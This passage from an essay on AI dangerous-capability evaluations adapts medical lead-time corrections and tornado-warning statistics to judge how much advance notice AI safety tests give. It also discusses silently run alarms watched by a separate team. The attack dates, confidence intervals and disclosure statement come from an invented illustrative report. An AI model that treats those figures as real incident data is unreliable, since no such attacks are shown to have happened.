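Breast cancer researchers use the Duffy correction to estimate when a cancer would have been noticed without screening, based on an average sojourn time rather than written records. The AI counterpart would be the average time for which a test can detect a dangerous ability before people would notice it without the test. Nobody has measured this for any dangerous ability, so an evaluator would have to guess.

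Attack D shows what the guess does. There were 12 months between the positive test and the attack. If people were certain to notice the danger at some point before the attack, the Duffy formula for patients who died of their cancer gives the net lead time:

| Assumed average sojourn time | Estimated net lead time |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.0 months |
| 6 months | 4.1 months |
| 24 months | 5.5 months |
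| 120 months | 5.9 months |

The estimate never exceeds 6 months, half of the interval, however long the assumed sojourn time, because the formula's exponential distribution makes early recognition at least as likely as late recognition. But if we date recognition to the official inquiry, the true figure for attack D is 8 months. With thousands of patients, such errors partly cancel out. Vratanar and Pohar Perme needed a few thousand cancers in each group for stable estimates. An AI evaluator may have only half a dozen incidents, several of them involving related models.

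Sojourn time in AI depends on the threshold and the test, and it also shrinks when progress speeds up. An estimate from two-year-old models could therefore be badly wrong for current ones.

Small models are an exception because researchers can train many copies and date each stage directly, as Howe did. But they don't need the formula if they can observe the dates.

Two other practices from medical research transfer better to AI evaluation. The German registry study reported its result under three different sojourn times, and AI evaluators can likewise report theirs under several recognition proxies. Hospitals can also run an alarm silently, as Yang and colleagues recommend, so that it doesn't influence the doctors whose reactions researchers use to date the danger. An AI company could hide a new alarm from the staff who watch a model for its first few months, while a separate team monitors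 the alarm and steps in if it points to serious danger.

### Whether small samples can bear this

Estimates based on six attacks are very uncertain. In the invented report, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of attacks with enough warning runs from 0.4 to 64 per cent. But the uncorrected average of 6 months is no more certain, since it comes from only four of the six attacks, so the small sample is no reason to prefer it.

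Most of the corrections also take only simple arithmetic, such as including two zeros in an average or subtracting a month, and need no statistical model. A small sample makes it easier to list every case. Only recognition time involves much guesswork, and evaluators can report it as a range. With one or two events, they should give the dates and leave out the average.

A small sample can't support a search for the best threshold. Howe requires at least five runs without the event in each part of his data, a rule he adopted after an attempt with too few produced a meaningless fit. An evaluator with less data than that should take the threshold from another source, such as an expert's judgement, and say so.

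Lack of time may be a bigger obstacle than sample size. McCaslin and colleagues supply a three-page reporting template because staff often run and review these tests under intense pressure. Including the dates of the signal, publication, action and event would add a few lines to it.

### Whether strict accounting discourages early alarms

If companies have to publish every false alarm, they may wait until they are sure before giving a warning. Something like this happened with tornado warnings. After deadly tornadoes in spring 2011, there were calls for fewer false alarms. Brooks and Correia found that forecasters then seemed to demand more evidence before issuing a warning. The share of tornadoes warned in advance fell from 70 per cent in 2011 to 47 per cent in 2014, and the average notice for those tornadoes fell by about three minutes. A shorter standard length for warnings contributed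 to both changes. Forecasters' ability to tell tornadoes from other storms stayed about the same. Under the conditions at the time, lowering the false alarm ratio by one percentage point meant lowering the share of tornadoes warned by about two points.

The official targets may have rewarded this. According to Bewley and colleagues, the service met its target for false alarms in 9 of the 12 years from 2011, but consistently missed its targets for lead time and for the share of tornadoes it warned of.

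The objection is therefore a good reason not to set a target for false alarms alone, but a weaker reason not to count them, because counting misses as zero rewards a lower threshold. If the invented company lowered its threshold and gave three months of notice, counted from publication, for the two attacks it missed, its average would rise from 3.3 to 4.3 months. Readers could then weigh that gain against the extra false alarms. Where a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, evaluators can set the threshold by the share of misses they will accept, as De Negri and colleagues suggest.

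Companies should also be free to raise a provisional alarm without counting it as a firm one. OpenAI raised a provisional alarm for Astra 25 days before its firm finding. Listing provisional and firm alarms separately avoids penalizing companies for raising an alarm early.

### A model statement

The company in the invented report could publish the following:

> Before testing, the company published the version of the test, the alarm threshold and its definition of an attack, and has changed none of them. It has not yet compared the test with rival tests on the same models. Six attacks followed. The test gave 2, 4, 6 and 12 months of notice for four of them and missed two. Of five other alarms, three were false, with no attack within 24 months, and two are still open after 8 and 15 months. The company published each result one month after the test. Counted from publication, with missed attacks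 as zero, the average notice was 3.3 months. The average gain was 0.5 months over the first public concern and 1.7 months over the first official inquiry. Safeguards take six months to build, and the published results left that much time before one attack in six (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 64 per cent). Outside organisations had the safeguards ready four months before that attack. Without the test, they would have finished between one and six months later than they did.
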